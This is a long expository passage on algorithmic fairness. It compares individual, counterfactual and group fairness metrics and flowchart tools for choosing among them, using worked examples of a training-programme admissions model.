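The condition has no moral content until someone decides how to measure the distance between individuals. Dwork and colleagues want the measure to be public and open to revision, and suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organization might propose it. They expect it to be only "society's current best approximation to the truth".

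Suppose applicants from group A average 65 points on the programme's test and those from group B average 50, with the same spread around each average. Mira, from group B, scores 58, and Tom, from group A, scores 73. If distance depends on current scores, Mira and Tom are 0.30 apart. The lottery gives her a 36% chance and him a 66% chance, a difference just within the limit. This measure expresses formal equality of opportunity, since only applicants' current qualifications affect their chances.

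The director could instead compare people by their rank within their own group, as Roemer does. Mira and Tom are both 8 points above their group's average, so the distance between them is zero and the same lottery is unfair to her. This measure expresses a luck-egalitarian view, and Dwork and colleagues describe it as one philosophy behind affirmative action. Where a group has had less access to resources, its members' scores do not fully reflect their potential, so it makes sense to treat its strongest members like the strongest members of the other group.

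The measure also limits how far apart the groups' selection rates can be. Each applicant from B can be paired with one from A who scored 15 points more. If the measure uses present scores, the partners are 0.30 apart, so their chances of selection differ by at most 0.30 and the groups' selection rates by at most 30 percentage points. If it uses rank, the partners are identical, so the selection rates must be equal. Dwork and her co-authors prove that, in general, the largest gap the condition permits is the smallest average distance between partners that any such matching of the two groups can achieve, called the earthmover distance.

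Individual fairness does little to protect groups that differ greatly. In an example from the same paper, a tenth of the population belongs to a protected group. Nine tenths of that group have low credit scores, as do an equal number of people outside it. A lender who dislikes the group shows everyone with a low score a hostile message instead of a loan offer. People with similar scores get similar treatment, but the lender drives away 90% of the group and only 10% of everyone else. For such cases, Dwork and colleagues would require statistical parity between the groups and require similar treatment of similar people only within each group.

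A measure that includes very many features can be just as weak. If enough details count, every applicant is far from every other, and the measure allows the director to treat them all as she likes.

### Is there a conflict with group fairness?

Imagine that an employer adjusts its model so that women and men get interviews at the same rate, and a man who misses out points to women with very similar qualifications who were luckier. Researchers often present this as individual fairness colliding with group fairness. Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the real disagreement is about why the groups differ. Either family of tests can express either answer:

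| Why the groups differ | Individual test | Group test |
|---|---|---|
| People's own choices | Similarity of unadjusted records | Calibration |
| Unjust social structures | Similarity after adjusting for group disadvantage | Statistical parity |

Suppose a college concludes that unfair obstacles cost one group's applicants an average of 100 points on the SAT. It can then treat a score of 1500 from that group like a score of 1600 from the other. An applicant from the other group may lose his place to someone with a lower raw score, but he can't object that the other applicant was less qualified without disputing the college's belief about the obstacles. An individual test and a group test conflict only if one comes from the top row and the other from the bottom, and two group tests from different rows also conflict.

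Binns also separates individual fairness from "individual justice", the idea that each person deserves to be judged on their own circumstances instead of by generalization. A model that passes a test of individual fairness still gives the same result to everyone with the same recorded features. Anyone who objects to generalization itself in a decision therefore has a reason to reject machine learning for it, whichever fairness test the model passes.

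Binns seems right that choosing between the rows matters more than choosing between the columns, but the two tests within the same row protect different people. Selecting applicants from group B by lottery satisfies statistical parity, but it gives Mira the same chance as the weakest applicant in her group, while a group A applicant with the same rank as that weakest applicant has no chance. The adjusted individual test forbids this. It can also allow for circumstances that cut across groups. Binns mentions an applicant who takes an exam in her second language and is probably more able than her mark suggests. A college can adjust for that whichever protected group she belongs to.

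### Objections to similarity

Fleisher accepts that fairness often requires treating similar people similarly but denies that the two are the same thing. A college that rejects every applicant treats similar people similarly, and so does a court that arbitrarily raises every defendant's risk score. He thinks the rejected applicants could properly complain of unfairness, though someone could call both cases wrong for a different reason. His examples are not a reason to prefer group metrics, however, since a college that rejects everyone also selects every group at the same rate.

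Fleisher has a more serious worry, that the approach is circular. At one university, racism on campus and among employers makes white students more likely to succeed, and an admissions model learns to prefer them. Another university adds points to Black applicants' test scores, so that 1250 counts like a white applicant's 1400. Each university can construct a similarity measure that its own model satisfies. People can call the first model unfair and the second fair, or less unfair, only if they already have a view about when race may count. Fleisher thinks the most promising reply is that people can use a measure to collect moral judgements they have already made and to help identify cases that violate them. That would be enough for the director, who needs a usable test more than a definition of fairness.

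She would still have to obtain the judgements. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) describes the difficulty of learning the measure as a barrier to using individual fairness in practice. It presents an algorithm that learns from answers to questions like "is this person more similar to that one or to the other?", which are easier to answer than questions that ask for a number. Fleisher warns that the people who answer may share a prejudice. Random mistakes cancel out as more people take part, but a shared bias remains. He recommends checking the result with group metrics, which can reveal biases that show up only in the aggregate.

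Fleisher also argues that some decisions involve values that no single number can combine. An admissions committee cannot choose between Bridget, who volunteers for a charity, and Claire, who wins science competitions. When Claire retakes the SAT and gains 20 points, the committee still can't choose between them, although it is sure that Claire's new application is better than her old one. If being unable to choose meant that two applications were equally far from an ideal one, Claire's old and new applications would both be as far from it as Bridget's. That contradicts the new application being better, and so closer to the ideal, than the old one.

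The argument assumes that the committee has to measure distance from an ideal. The committee could instead put Bridget at a distance of 0.05 from both of Claire's applications, and put those two applications 0.01 apart. These distances are consistent, and under them the two women must have nearly equal chances. Defending 0.05 against 0.02 or 0.20 is still hard, because the committee would need a view about how much charity work and science prizes differ as grounds for a place.

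### Would the decision have been different?

Mira might complain instead that she would have got in if she had belonged to group A. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, made this complaint into a test. Let X be everything on record about a person apart from her group, and let D(A) and D(B) be the decisions she would receive as a member of each group. For someone in group B with record x, the decision is counterfactually fair if

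**P(D(A) = 1 | X = x, G = B) = P(D(B) = 1 | X = x, G = B)**

The same must hold for people in group A. The test applies person by person because an average can hide offsetting wrongs. If a system harmed half a group because of their membership and favoured the other half for the same reason, the average effect would be zero.

Nobody can observe the decision Mira would have received in another life, so the test needs a causal model. This consists of a graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects, a set of equations that give the size of each effect, and some background factors that nothing else in the graph causes. Suppose that schools in group B's neighbourhoods teach less mathematics, and that people in B prepare less for the test because more of them have good jobs to go back to. The graph then has two paths from group to decision:

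- group → maths lessons → test score → decision
- group → hours of preparation → test score → decision

Let b be 1 for members of group B and 0 for members of group A, and let the background factors u₁, u₂ and u₃ average zero in both groups. The equations might be:

lessons per week = 5 − 2b + u₁

hours of preparation = 20 − 5b + u₂

test score = 20 + 5 × lessons + hours + u₃

These give the groups' average scores of 65 and 50. Mira had 3 lessons a week, prepared for 18 hours and scored 58. Working out her counterfactual score takes three steps, which the literature calls abduction, action and prediction:

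1. Infer her background factors from her record. She had the usual number of lessons for her group, so u₁ = 0. She prepared 3 hours more than average, so u₂ = 3. The equation for the test predicts 20 + 15 + 18 = 53 and she scored 58, so u₃ = 5.
2. Change the group by setting b to 0, and keep the background factors as they are.
3. Recompute everything that depends on the group. She now has 5 lessons and 23 hours of preparation, and her score is 20 + 25 + 23 + 5 = 73.

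If the programme admits everyone with at least 65 points, it rejects Mira but would have admitted her as a member of group A, so its rule is not counterfactually fair. The simplest way to make the rule counterfactually fair is to use only information that group membership does not affect. In this model, the director could admit everyone who scores above their own group's average, because Mira would be 8 points above the average in either group.

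Removing group membership from the data does not solve the problem either. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer who knows that aggressive drivers like red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also like red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else, so pricing by colour alone overcharges them. If the data include each driver's race, the model can subtract the part of the preference for red cars that race explains and use the rest as evidence of aggression.

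Kusner and his co-authors tried counterfactual fairness on a survey of 21,790 American law students, using earlier grades and entrance exam scores to predict first-year grades. A model that used all the data, including race and sex, had a typical error of 0.873. Leaving out race and sex raised this to 0.894. Two counterfactually fair models had errors of 0.918 and 0.929, about 5% and 6% above the full model. The comparison may overstate the loss of accuracy, because it measures error against first-year grades that the researchers believe are biased by race and sex.

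In Mira's case, the fair rule gives both groups the same selection rate. Kusner and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the records reveal the background factors exactly and those factors are unrelated to group. One paper later called counterfactual fairness "basically demographic parity", and *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes the claim. A rule can satisfy one without the other. Drawing only group B's names from a hat can give equal selection rates, but it makes Mira's chance depend on her group. And if only the most determined people in B applied, its applicants would have better background factors on average, and a counterfactually fair rule could admit them at a higher rate than A's applicants.

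### Which causal paths are acceptable?

Mira's counterfactual score of 73 rests on the assumption that every effect of her group is unfair. Kusner and his co-authors also offer a path-specific version. Their example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where women's choice of more competitive courses lowered their admission rate. If that choice was free, a fair system may allow its effect on admissions, and only an effect of sex that doesn't pass through the choice of course would be discrimination. The path-specific test therefore changes the group along the unfair paths and keeps the variables on acceptable paths at their actual values.

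For Mira, the result depends on which paths the director considers unfair:

| Unfair paths | Lessons | Hours | Score for comparison | At a pass mark of 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 | 18 | 58 | Rejected |
| Preparation only | 3 | 23 | 63 | Rejected |
| Schools only | 5 | 18 | 68 | Admitted |
| Both | 5 | 23 | 73 | Admitted |

Which paths count as unfair depends on the conception of equal opportunity. Under formal equality, group membership is a problem only if it affects the decision without going through a relevant qualification, for instance if an examiner marks down people from B, so Mira's score stays at 58. For Rawls, if hours of preparation show her willingness to use her talent, only the path through schools is unfair, and her score becomes 68. Roemer attributes even a group's lower average effort to circumstances, so he would count both paths as unfair and give her 73.

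Counterfactual fairness removes only the luck of belonging to a particular group. A luck egalitarian who thinks native talent is also undeserved would want a further correction, which no row provides. Mira's u₃ of 5 may well be talent, and the test leaves it untouched because her group did not cause it.

Kusner and colleagues suggest that their approach makes the conflict between group metrics irrelevant. They argue that if group membership causes the label, decisions should be based on a version of the label with that influence removed, which has equal base rates across groups by construction. This works for a director who considers every causal path from group membership to the label unfair. But a director who accepts the path through preparation still has unequal base rates and must choose which error rates to equalize.

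### Can anyone switch a person's group?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, doubt that changing b from 1 to 0 describes anything coherent when b stands for sex or race. They start from religion, where a believer's practices and doctrines make up her religion rather than result from it. They argue that sex and race are likewise made up of social facts, including many that a causal graph shows as effects.

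This casts doubt on modularity, the assumption that an analyst can remove one arrow from the graph without changing what anything else in it means. In the Berkeley case, removing the arrow from sex to choice of department assumes that "sex" would mean the same thing in a world where it had no influence on what people study. If expectations about women's work are part of what being a woman means in our society, removing the arrow also changes the variable "sex", and we may learn nothing about real applicants from the result. Likewise, if growing up where schools are poor is part of what it means to belong to group B, Mira could not belong to group A and otherwise be the same person with the same background.

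Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) argue in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* that whether a modeller can switch a person's race in a counterfactual depends on what race is. If races do not exist, as some philosophers hold, there is nothing to switch. If race is a position in a hierarchy created by history and power, it is doubtful that anyone can vary it separately from that hierarchy. If race were just skin colour and similar biological traits, it would be easy to vary, but Kasirzadeh and Smart regard that theory as scientifically outdated.

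Kasirzadeh and Smart point out that every counterfactual requires a choice about which imaginary world is most like ours. Suppose a college rejects Nora, who is Latina. To test whether it would have admitted her if she were not Latina, we must decide whether that Nora still has the same neighbourhood, first language and school. These choices can change whether she gets in, and the facts about the actual world do not settle which version is the right comparison. Kasirzadeh and Smart do not reject all such tests, but they want modellers to state what they take race to be, whom they consulted, what they lose by turning race into a variable, and whether their choice could hinder efforts against racial injustice.

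Kusner and his co-authors anticipated part of this. They treat a change of race as shorthand for many smaller changes, each of which may be possible even if making them all at once is not. For example, experiments that vary the name on a résumé change the employer's perception of the applicant's race. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that people cannot say what a perception of race is without first saying what race is.

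Their answer is a weak reply to the experiments. An employer who calls back fewer applicants with Black-sounding names is responding to a signal of race, whatever race is. But the experiment shows only how the employer responds, not how an applicant's education would have gone in another group. The director can narrow her question in the same way by asking what Mira would have scored with five maths lessons a week. Answering that requires evidence about teaching, but no theory of what it means to belong to group B. She then has to defend choosing lessons as the thing to change. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) presents this as a strength of causal models, because they expose assumptions that intuitive ideas of fairness leave hidden.

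Making assumptions explicit does not make them testable. Suppose half of group A scores 60 and half scores 80, while half of group B scores 45 and half scores 65. Perhaps being in B lowers everyone's score by 15 points. Or perhaps people who would score 80 in A score 45 in B, and people who would score 60 in A score 65 in B. Both models fit the data perfectly. Now suppose the pass mark is 70 and an applicant from B is rejected with 65. Under the first model, she would have scored 80 in A and passed, so she has a complaint. Under the second, she would have scored 60 and still failed, so she has none. The second model is less plausible, but no amount of data on these scores could rule it out. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations, even experimental ones, and advise treating any model as provisional.

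The result can also depend on which counterfactual test is used. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) proposes a test in which the analyst specifies the factors that make up a person's opportunities. When those factors included the entrance exam score, all four predictors the paper tested on the law school data failed, including one that satisfied the usual kind of counterfactual fairness.

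### What a causal constraint can cost

Even when people agree on the model, enforcing a causal criterion can leave everyone less satisfied with the result. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and Their Consequences*, Nilforoshan and colleagues (2022) examined several such criteria, including path-specific ones. They proved that in almost every case, in a precise mathematical sense, a policy that meets one of these criteria has an available alternative that everyone who values both academic preparation and diversity would prefer. Under one prominent criterion, a college would have to admit all applicants with the same probability, whatever their qualifications.

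Requiring counterfactual fairness can turn admissions into a lottery. Suppose test scores are 50, 60 or 70, and a college sees only each applicant's score and group. An applicant in group B might have scored the same or 10 points higher in group A, and an applicant in group A might have scored the same or 10 points lower in group B, within the limits of the scale. Nobody can tell which would have happened to a given applicant. To be counterfactually fair, the college must give each applicant a chance of admission equal to the average of the chances she might have had in the other group.

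The highest chance any applicant has is an average of other applicants' chances. None of those is higher, so they must all equal it. The same reasoning applies to each of those applicants, then to the people they might have been, and so on until everybody has the same chance. A college could instead keep the number of places for each group and fill them with the best-prepared applicants from that group. Its intake would be just as diverse and better prepared.

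This result doesn't apply to Mira's model because her record reveals exactly what she would have scored in group A, which real records seldom do. Still, the theorem evaluates a policy by the students it admits. Someone who believes that the college wrongs an applicant whenever her group changes her chances might accept a less prepared intake to avoid that wrong, just as a court accepts some wrongful acquittals to respect defendants' rights. That defence is stronger when an examiner marks down group B than when a long chain of causes leads from group B to fewer maths lessons. In the second case, a college that values preparation and diversity has good reason to pursue them directly.

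### When each test beats a group metric

Individual fairness is the better choice when people broadly agree on what makes two cases alike and the records capture it. For example, two patients with the same heart condition and the same risk of complications have a claim to the same treatment. If they are treated differently, equal treatment rates for men and women would not resolve either patient's complaint. Comparing individuals is also useful when people may be treated unfairly within a group, as when an employer deliberately picks weak minority candidates, or when groups are too small for reliable averages.

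Comparing individuals also makes complaints easier to prove. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argue in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* that any failure of individual fairness should be provable from finite evidence. Under Dwork's condition, two people are enough if the similarity measure is public and the system discloses their chances of each outcome. An applicant who suspects unequal true positive rates needs the outcomes of many other people, some of whom the programme never admitted. However, a group metric will catch harms that no pair of similar people reveals if the groups are far apart on the measure or the people who built it may share a prejudice.

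A counterfactual test is more useful when the dispute is about whether group membership changed the decision. Makhlouf and colleagues call causal criteria the most reliable for disparate treatment, the American legal term for treating someone differently because of a protected trait. They describe a screening system at St George's Hospital Medical School that learned from years when staff rejected applications with poor English. The system began counting applicants' birthplaces and addresses against them, and kept doing so after non-native speakers' English had improved. An auditor could expose such a system by changing the birthplace on an application and resubmitting it. If the result stays the same, the system may still be using the address as a substitute, so the auditor has to vary that too.

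Path-specific tests are worth using when a gap in selection rates has a known intermediate cause, such as choice of course, and the people concerned can agree on whether that cause is acceptable. A group metric can also account for course choice by comparing people within each course, but it can't estimate what Mira would have scored at a better school. For that, the director needs good evidence of how much the extra lessons raise scores, preferably from schools that added them. Without that evidence, the adjustment to Mira's score is a guess, and the director would do better to compare selection and error rates, which don't depend on a causal model.

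## Can a step-by-step procedure pick the metric?

Several research teams have turned the choice of a metric into a flowchart. The user answers questions about the system, and each answer narrows the options until one metric is left. The director of the training programme could work through such a chart in an afternoon. Whether she could rely on the result depends on how many of the questions can be answered with evidence.

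### Three selection tools

*Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018) introduced an open-source toolkit for auditing models, which comes with an early chart called the fairness tree. Users first decide whether they care about who gets selected or about the system's mistakes. If they care about selection, they choose between equal numbers from each group and numbers in proportion to each group's size. If they care about mistakes, they follow the rule of thumb about burdens and benefits, comparing false positives when a decision punishes people and false negatives when it helps them. A clinic that screens for diabetes would therefore compare how often it misses diabetic patients in each group.

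The AI Verify Foundation in Singapore has adapted this tree for its own users. Analysts who follow Amsterdam's *Fairness Handbook* use a fairness tree after working out which groups a system might harm and how. Cheng's *What is the Fairness Tree?*, a pilot version from Carnegie Mellon University, advises users who cannot answer a question to follow one branch to the end, then the other, and pick whichever definition they prefer. This is sensible, but the user is then choosing the metric, and the tree has only reduced the options to two.

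Ruf and Detyniecki, who work for the insurer AXA, offer a more detailed tree called the Fairness Compass. Its main decision points are these:

- Policy: does a law or an internal rule aim to boost a disadvantaged group? If so, the user chooses between equal numbers and equal rates. When ten women and two men apply for a job, equal numbers could mean interviewing two of each, and equal rates could mean interviewing five women and one man.
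- Base rates: are they equal, or should the user treat them as equal? Either answer leads to statistical parity or its conditional version. A diagnostic system should reflect the fact that 99% of breast cancer occurs in women, but a gap in admission exams may come from unequal schooling.
- Ground truth: can anyone establish the true outcome? A biopsy can show whether a tumour is malignant, but nobody has a full record of who reoffends, because some offenders are never caught.
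- Label bias: if people's judgements supplied the labels, can someone correct them? If not, the user should avoid metrics that depend on true outcomes.
- Explaining variables: does some legitimate factor account for the gap, as working hours might for salaries? If so, conditional statistical parity applies.
- Precision or recall: precision is another name for the positive predictive value, and recall for the true positive rate. Burdens usually call for precision and benefits for recall.
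- Output and errors: does the system produce a score or a decision, and which kind of error matters more?

Makhlouf and colleagues base their decision diagram on thirteen criteria and begin with the law. A claim of disparate treatment leads to causal metrics. A claim of disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice harms a protected group more than others, leaves the other metrics available. Users then choose individual fairness if someone might be gaming the group averages, or if people face discrimination for a combination of traits, such as being both Black and a woman. An official standard for selection rates leads to statistical parity, and so does an unreliable label. The remaining users choose between precision and recall, between false positives and false negatives, and between a fixed threshold and one that moves, as a bank's does with the economy.

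Unlike the other two tools, this diagram also includes warnings along the way. For example, a user who ends at predictive parity because false positives matter most also learns that she must not use true positive rate parity, which ignores false positives.

### Which questions have factual answers?

Makhlouf and colleagues write that checking their criteria does not usually take expertise in the field concerned. That is true of a few of them, such as whether the threshold is fixed. Most of the questions in these tools combine something the user can look up with something she has to judge:

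| Question | What evidence can settle | What the user has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a policy to boost a group? | Whether a law or rule exists | Whether to adopt one |
| Are base rates equal? | The recorded rates | Whether to treat unequal rates as equal |
| Is there ground truth? | Whether someone can verify the outcome | Whether that outcome is the one that matters |
| Is there an explaining variable? | Whether it accounts for the gap | Whether people may gain or lose by it |
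| Precision or recall? | The value of each rate | Whose complaint counts more |
| False positives or false negatives? | What each error does to people | How bad each effect is |
| Score or decision? | How staff use the output | Little |

The choice between precision and recall involves the most hidden moral judgment, although it sounds the most technical. Ruf and Detyniecki recommend precision for punitive decisions because it limits how many people the system wrongly suspects. But the bail court from the earlier example had equal precision for both groups and still jailed harmless defendants in group A three times as often as those in group B. Someone who worries about wrongful suspicion could want either equal precision or equal false positive rates, and knowing that a decision is punitive is not enough to choose between them.

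The question about base rates has a different flaw, because equal base rates are a poor reason to stop checking error rates. In Ruf and Detyniecki's insurance example, men and women have equal base rates, so their rule leaves only statistical parity and related metrics. Yet one version of the fraud detector in the same paper flags exactly a third of each sex's claims but flags 9 of 24 honest men (38%) and only 3 of 18 honest women (17%).

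### Testing the tools

A procedure that picks the right metric should give careful users the same result for the same case. The COMPAS data on rearrests are a hard test, because reasonable people disagree about almost every answer. Here are four ways through the Fairness Compass:

| Answer about the rearrest data | Resulting metric |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows who really reoffended | Statistical parity |
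| Past injustice caused the gap, so treat base rates as equal | Statistical parity |
| Rearrest is a good enough record, and precision matters most | Predictive parity |
| Rearrest is a good enough record, recall matters most, and false positives are the worst error | False positive rate parity |

In the 2016 dispute, the news organization ProPublica attacked COMPAS for unequal false positive rates, and the company behind it, Northpointe, defended it by citing predictive parity. Each side could have used the Compass to justify its position. The last row is also odd because a user who puts recall first and then worries about false positives ends up with a metric that does not measure recall.

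Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *FairCompass*, built the Compass into software for exploring how a model treats different subgroups. They found that a user with the COMPAS data can reasonably end at statistical parity, which they consider a limitation of the tree. Police watch minority communities more closely and so make more arrests there, and Liu, Chen and colleagues fear that assessing all groups in the same way would perpetuate that history. Makhlouf and colleagues instead recommend statistical parity in response to the same policing, because nobody knows how much of the gap in arrests reflects real behaviour. Their argument seems better, because equal rates of high-risk predictions would at least offset some of the inflated arrests. But elsewhere in their guide they find false positive rate parity acceptable for criminal risk assessment.

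Their advice on loans also changes. They first recommend true positive rate parity, because lending to as many deserving applicants as possible matters more for fairness than making sure every borrower deserves the loan. Later they recommend predictive parity, because a bank never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. The second reason is about what the bank can measure, which may differ from what it owes its applicants. That reason would also rule out their suggestion to use equalized odds for police searches in New York, since officers learn whether someone was carrying something illegal only by searching them.

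A user can also misread a question. To demonstrate their software, Liu and colleagues describe an imaginary practitioner who audits a model that predicts incomes for a lender. Asked about base rates, she notes that the data contain twice as many men as women and answers that the rates are unequal but should be equal. But a base rate is the share of each sex with the predicted income, which doesn't depend on how many men and women are in the data. She then accepts occupation as a legitimate explanation for differences in salary without considering why men and women hold different jobs.

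The guide by Makhlouf and colleagues contains a mathematical error too. One of its propositions states that a system with equalized odds always has equal accuracy across groups. Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are correct:

accuracy = p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − FPR)

Suppose the true positive rate is 0.8 and the false positive rate 0.1 in both groups, so equalized odds holds, while the base rates are 0.5 and 0.2. Then

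0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.85

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.88

This model recognizes negatives better than positives, so it is more accurate in the group with more negatives. The proposition's same claim about equal positive and negative predictive values is also false. In the variant of the training programme that admits 60 people from A, both predictive values are the same in the two groups, but the model is right about 86% of applicants in A and 92% in B. Someone who trusted the proposition would not think to check accuracy separately.

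Makhlouf and colleagues warn against following their diagram too rigidly and describe it as a guide. Liu and colleagues likewise worry that users will take whatever the tree yields as correct. Ruf and Detyniecki (2021), in *Explaining How Your AI System is Fair*, suggest a more modest use for such a tree, which is to publish the path a team took and its reason at each point. Their example is a rapid Covid-19 test that might be less accurate for some age groups. The developers would record that reliable labels exist, because a slower laboratory test can confirm each result. Someone who objects to the final metric could then find the answer they dispute. This works even if no tree is correct, and Ruf and Detyniecki say that no choice of metric is valid everywhere.

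### Buijsman's Rawlsian alternative

*Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (Buijsman, 2023) takes a bank through the Fairness Compass twice. The first time, the bank wants to improve disadvantaged groups' access to credit, so it answers that it has a policy to boost these groups and arrives at statistical parity. But Lydia Liu and others found in simulations that parity can lead a bank to give these groups many loans they cannot repay, which can leave them worse off. The second time, the bank answers that it has no such policy, its labels are reliable, and recall and false positives matter most. It arrives at false positive rate parity, which Buijsman thinks would prevent the harm. A well-meaning bank could give either set of answers, so it needs a theory that gives reasons for its answers and a way to check the result.

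Other procedures leave the same gap. An optimizer can list every model that cannot be made fairer without losing accuracy, but someone still has to choose from the list. Michele Loi and Markus Christen proposed scoring each model on six moral principles, such as maximizing total welfare, and weighting each score by the probability that the principle is true. Buijsman objects that nobody has a principled way to set the scores or the weights. Choosing between moral principles in the abstract may even be harder than deciding which error is worse in a particular case.

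Buijsman therefore adopts one theory, Rawls's, and works out what it requires. The result is two rules:

1. If a decision controls access to positions in society, as in hiring and education, fair equality of opportunity applies. Parity metrics fit it best, usually conditional statistical parity, but the decider should check that they leave the disadvantaged group better off.
2. For other decisions, the difference principle applies. The decider should do whatever makes the worst-off as well off as possible, and watch the metric for the error that affects their welfare most. In lending this is probably the false positive, and in medical diagnosis often the false negative.

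The second rule also covers the trade-off with accuracy. In a mortgage study that Buijsman discusses, a fairness correction raised the number of Black applicants approved from 4,722 to 12,494, while their average loan fell from about $258,000 to $164,000. The correction also raised the overall false positive rate by 362%. Under the difference principle, it is justified if Black applicants end up better off after counting the extra approvals, the smaller loans and the defaults, provided the bank can afford to keep lending.

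This is more useful than a tree, because a user can test a metric against its effects. But even when a user knows which error does the most damage, equalizing its rate can still hurt the worst-off. Suppose the director treats her programme as an ordinary benefit, where finishing is worth 1 to a trainee and dropping out is worth −2, because trainees borrow to pay the fees. False positives are now the most harmful error. Under the present model, the average applicant gains 0.20 in group A and 0.08 in group B. To equalize false positive rates and still fill 70 places, the director could admit about 41 people from A and 29 from B. Nearly all the extra people from B would drop out, and B's average would fall to about −0.09. The director would notice this if she followed Buijsman's requirement to look at absolute welfare, so that requirement matters more than the choice of metric.

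Applying the rules takes judgement too. Buijsman places healthcare under the second rule but concedes it might belong under the first, because people need their health to compete for positions. The worst-off in medicine could be the sickest patients or the poorest, and Buijsman prefers to define them as the poorest. Welfare is hard to measure or predict, especially over the long run, so he suggests starting with the good being distributed, such as loans or health.

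### From concept to conception to metric

Someone who rejects Rawls has no reason to follow either rule. *Measuring the right thing* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2025) acknowledges that the earlier paper defended its choice of Rawls only by appealing to his influence. It proposes a more general procedure that distinguishes a concept, which is a broad idea such as fairness, from a conception, which is a specific account of that idea. The user first works out what the concept is for and picks the conception that best serves this purpose in the setting at hand. She then breaks the conception down into things she can measure and justifies how much weight each gets.

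Their clearest example is insurance, which Joachim Baumann and Michele Loi had analysed. Insurance lets people share costs in two ways. Under risk solidarity, everyone shares the cost of everyone's risks, as in many health schemes. Under chance solidarity, only people with similar risks share the cost of bad luck, as in most car insurance. Suppose drivers in one town each cause an average of €600 of damage a year, and drivers in another town of the same size cause €400. Risk solidarity implies a premium of €500 in both towns, which satisfies statistical parity. Chance solidarity implies premiums of €600 and €400, which satisfies sufficiency because people who pay the same premium have the same expected damage whatever their group.

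Going from conception to metric is straightforward here, but choosing the conception is much harder. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp suggest that the purpose of fairness is to guide how people treat each other and to promote social harmony and trust. Supporters of either kind of solidarity could claim that theirs does this better. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp admit that competing conceptions can lead to different metrics and that arguments about them will remain difficult. They advise assessors to state which conception they adopted and why.

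They also warn that one metric is rarely enough. A lottery for jobs can satisfy statistical parity and still seem unfair, because people expect an employer to consider merit. An assessor may therefore need one metric for the distribution and another for the procedure, such as how well the people selected later perform.

### Seven questions in order

The useful parts of these procedures fit into a list of questions. People answering them still have to use moral judgement, but they make each judgement openly and at the point where it affects the metric.

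| Question | What the answer settles |
|---|---|
| 1. What does the decision distribute? | The benefit or burden to compare |
| 2. What gives someone a claim to it? | Which people to compare with each other |
| 3. Does the label record that claim? | Whether metrics that use the label are reliable |
| 4. Why do the groups differ? | Whether the decision should correct for the gap |
| 5. Which errors wrong people? | Which rates to compare |
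| 6. Which pattern should the distribution have? | Equality, a minimum for everyone, or the best result for the worst-off |
| 7. What does the law allow? | Which of the remaining rules the decider may use |

The order matters because the later answers depend on the earlier ones. The director cannot tell whether the instructors' marks are good labels until she knows what the labels should record. If trainees have a claim to a place because they can master the material, she should check the marks against their work. If the claim rests on need, even perfectly accurate marks would be the wrong label. She also has to decide who had a claim before she can say which errors treat people unjustly.

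Makhlouf and colleagues put the law first, which makes sense for someone preparing a lawsuit. For someone designing a system, the law works better as a final check, because it more often rules options out than picks one. If a statute prescribes a selection rate, the director can start there. And if the law forbids the rule she has chosen, she has to find the next best way to meet the same claim.

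### The training programme under three sets of answers

Suppose the director has to fill 70 places and knows only whether the model predicts that each applicant will finish. Within each group, she chooses at random among people with the same prediction. As before, applicants predicted to finish have an 80% chance of finishing, while those predicted not to finish have a 20% chance in group A and a 5% chance in group B.

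A first director believes that applicants have a claim to a place if they would finish. She trusts the marks, and she has found that the groups differ because many people in B have good jobs to go back to. In her view only rejected finishers are wronged, and they should be equally rare in both groups. Her answers lead to true positive rate parity, which the model already satisfies. She keeps it and admits 50 people from A and 20 from B:

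0.8 × 50 + 0.8 × 20 = 56 completers

A second director agrees with most of this, but her programme pays a stipend to everyone who enrols. Even a trainee who drops out gains something, and she thinks these undeserved gains should also be spread evenly. She therefore needs equalized odds. Let t be the true positive rate and f the false positive rate in both groups. Across the groups, 70 applicants would finish and 130 would not, so filling the places requires

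70t + 130f = 70

Group A limits how well she can do, because the model accepts 80% of the group's finishers and 20% of the others, a ratio of four to one. Under the best rule, she admits people from A only if the model accepts them, so t = 4f. Then 410f = 70, so f is about 0.17 and t about 0.68. To reach these rates, she admits 85% of the people the model accepts in A. In B, she admits 82% of the people it accepts and 14% of those it rejects.

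A third director thinks that every applicant has an equal claim to training, because unjust schooling explains why so few in B are ready for it. She chooses statistical parity and admits 35 people from each group. In A she draws 35 names from the 50 people the model accepts. In B she takes all 20 it accepts and draws 15 more from the 80 it rejects:

0.8 × 35 + 0.8 × 20 + 0.05 × 15 = 44.75 completers

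The three results, as averages over many lotteries, are:

| | Keep the model | Equalized odds | Statistical parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places for A | 50 | 42.7 | 35 |
| Places for B | 20 | 27.3 | 35 |
| Completers from A | 40 | 34.1 | 28 |
| Completers from B | 16 | 13.7 | 16.8 |
| All completers | 56 | 47.8 | 44.8 |

Equalized odds gives group B seven more places but about two fewer completers than the present model. All of B's net gain goes to people who drop out, and a finisher's chance of a place falls from 80% to 68% in both groups. Choosing equalized odds makes sense only if a place is worth having for its own sake, as it is with the stipend. A director who chose it just because it sounds like a strict form of fairness would harm the people she meant to protect.

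Statistical parity loses eleven completers and gains less than one from B. Bias in the instructors' marks would be a weak defence of it, because if they wrongly fail 15 capable people from B, drawing 15 names from the 80 rejected applicants would reach only about three of them. Both alternatives also give people with the same prediction different chances depending on their group. Under statistical parity, an applicant the model accepts has a 70% chance of a place if they belong to A but is certain of one if they belong to B, which may be unlawful where courts reject strict quotas.

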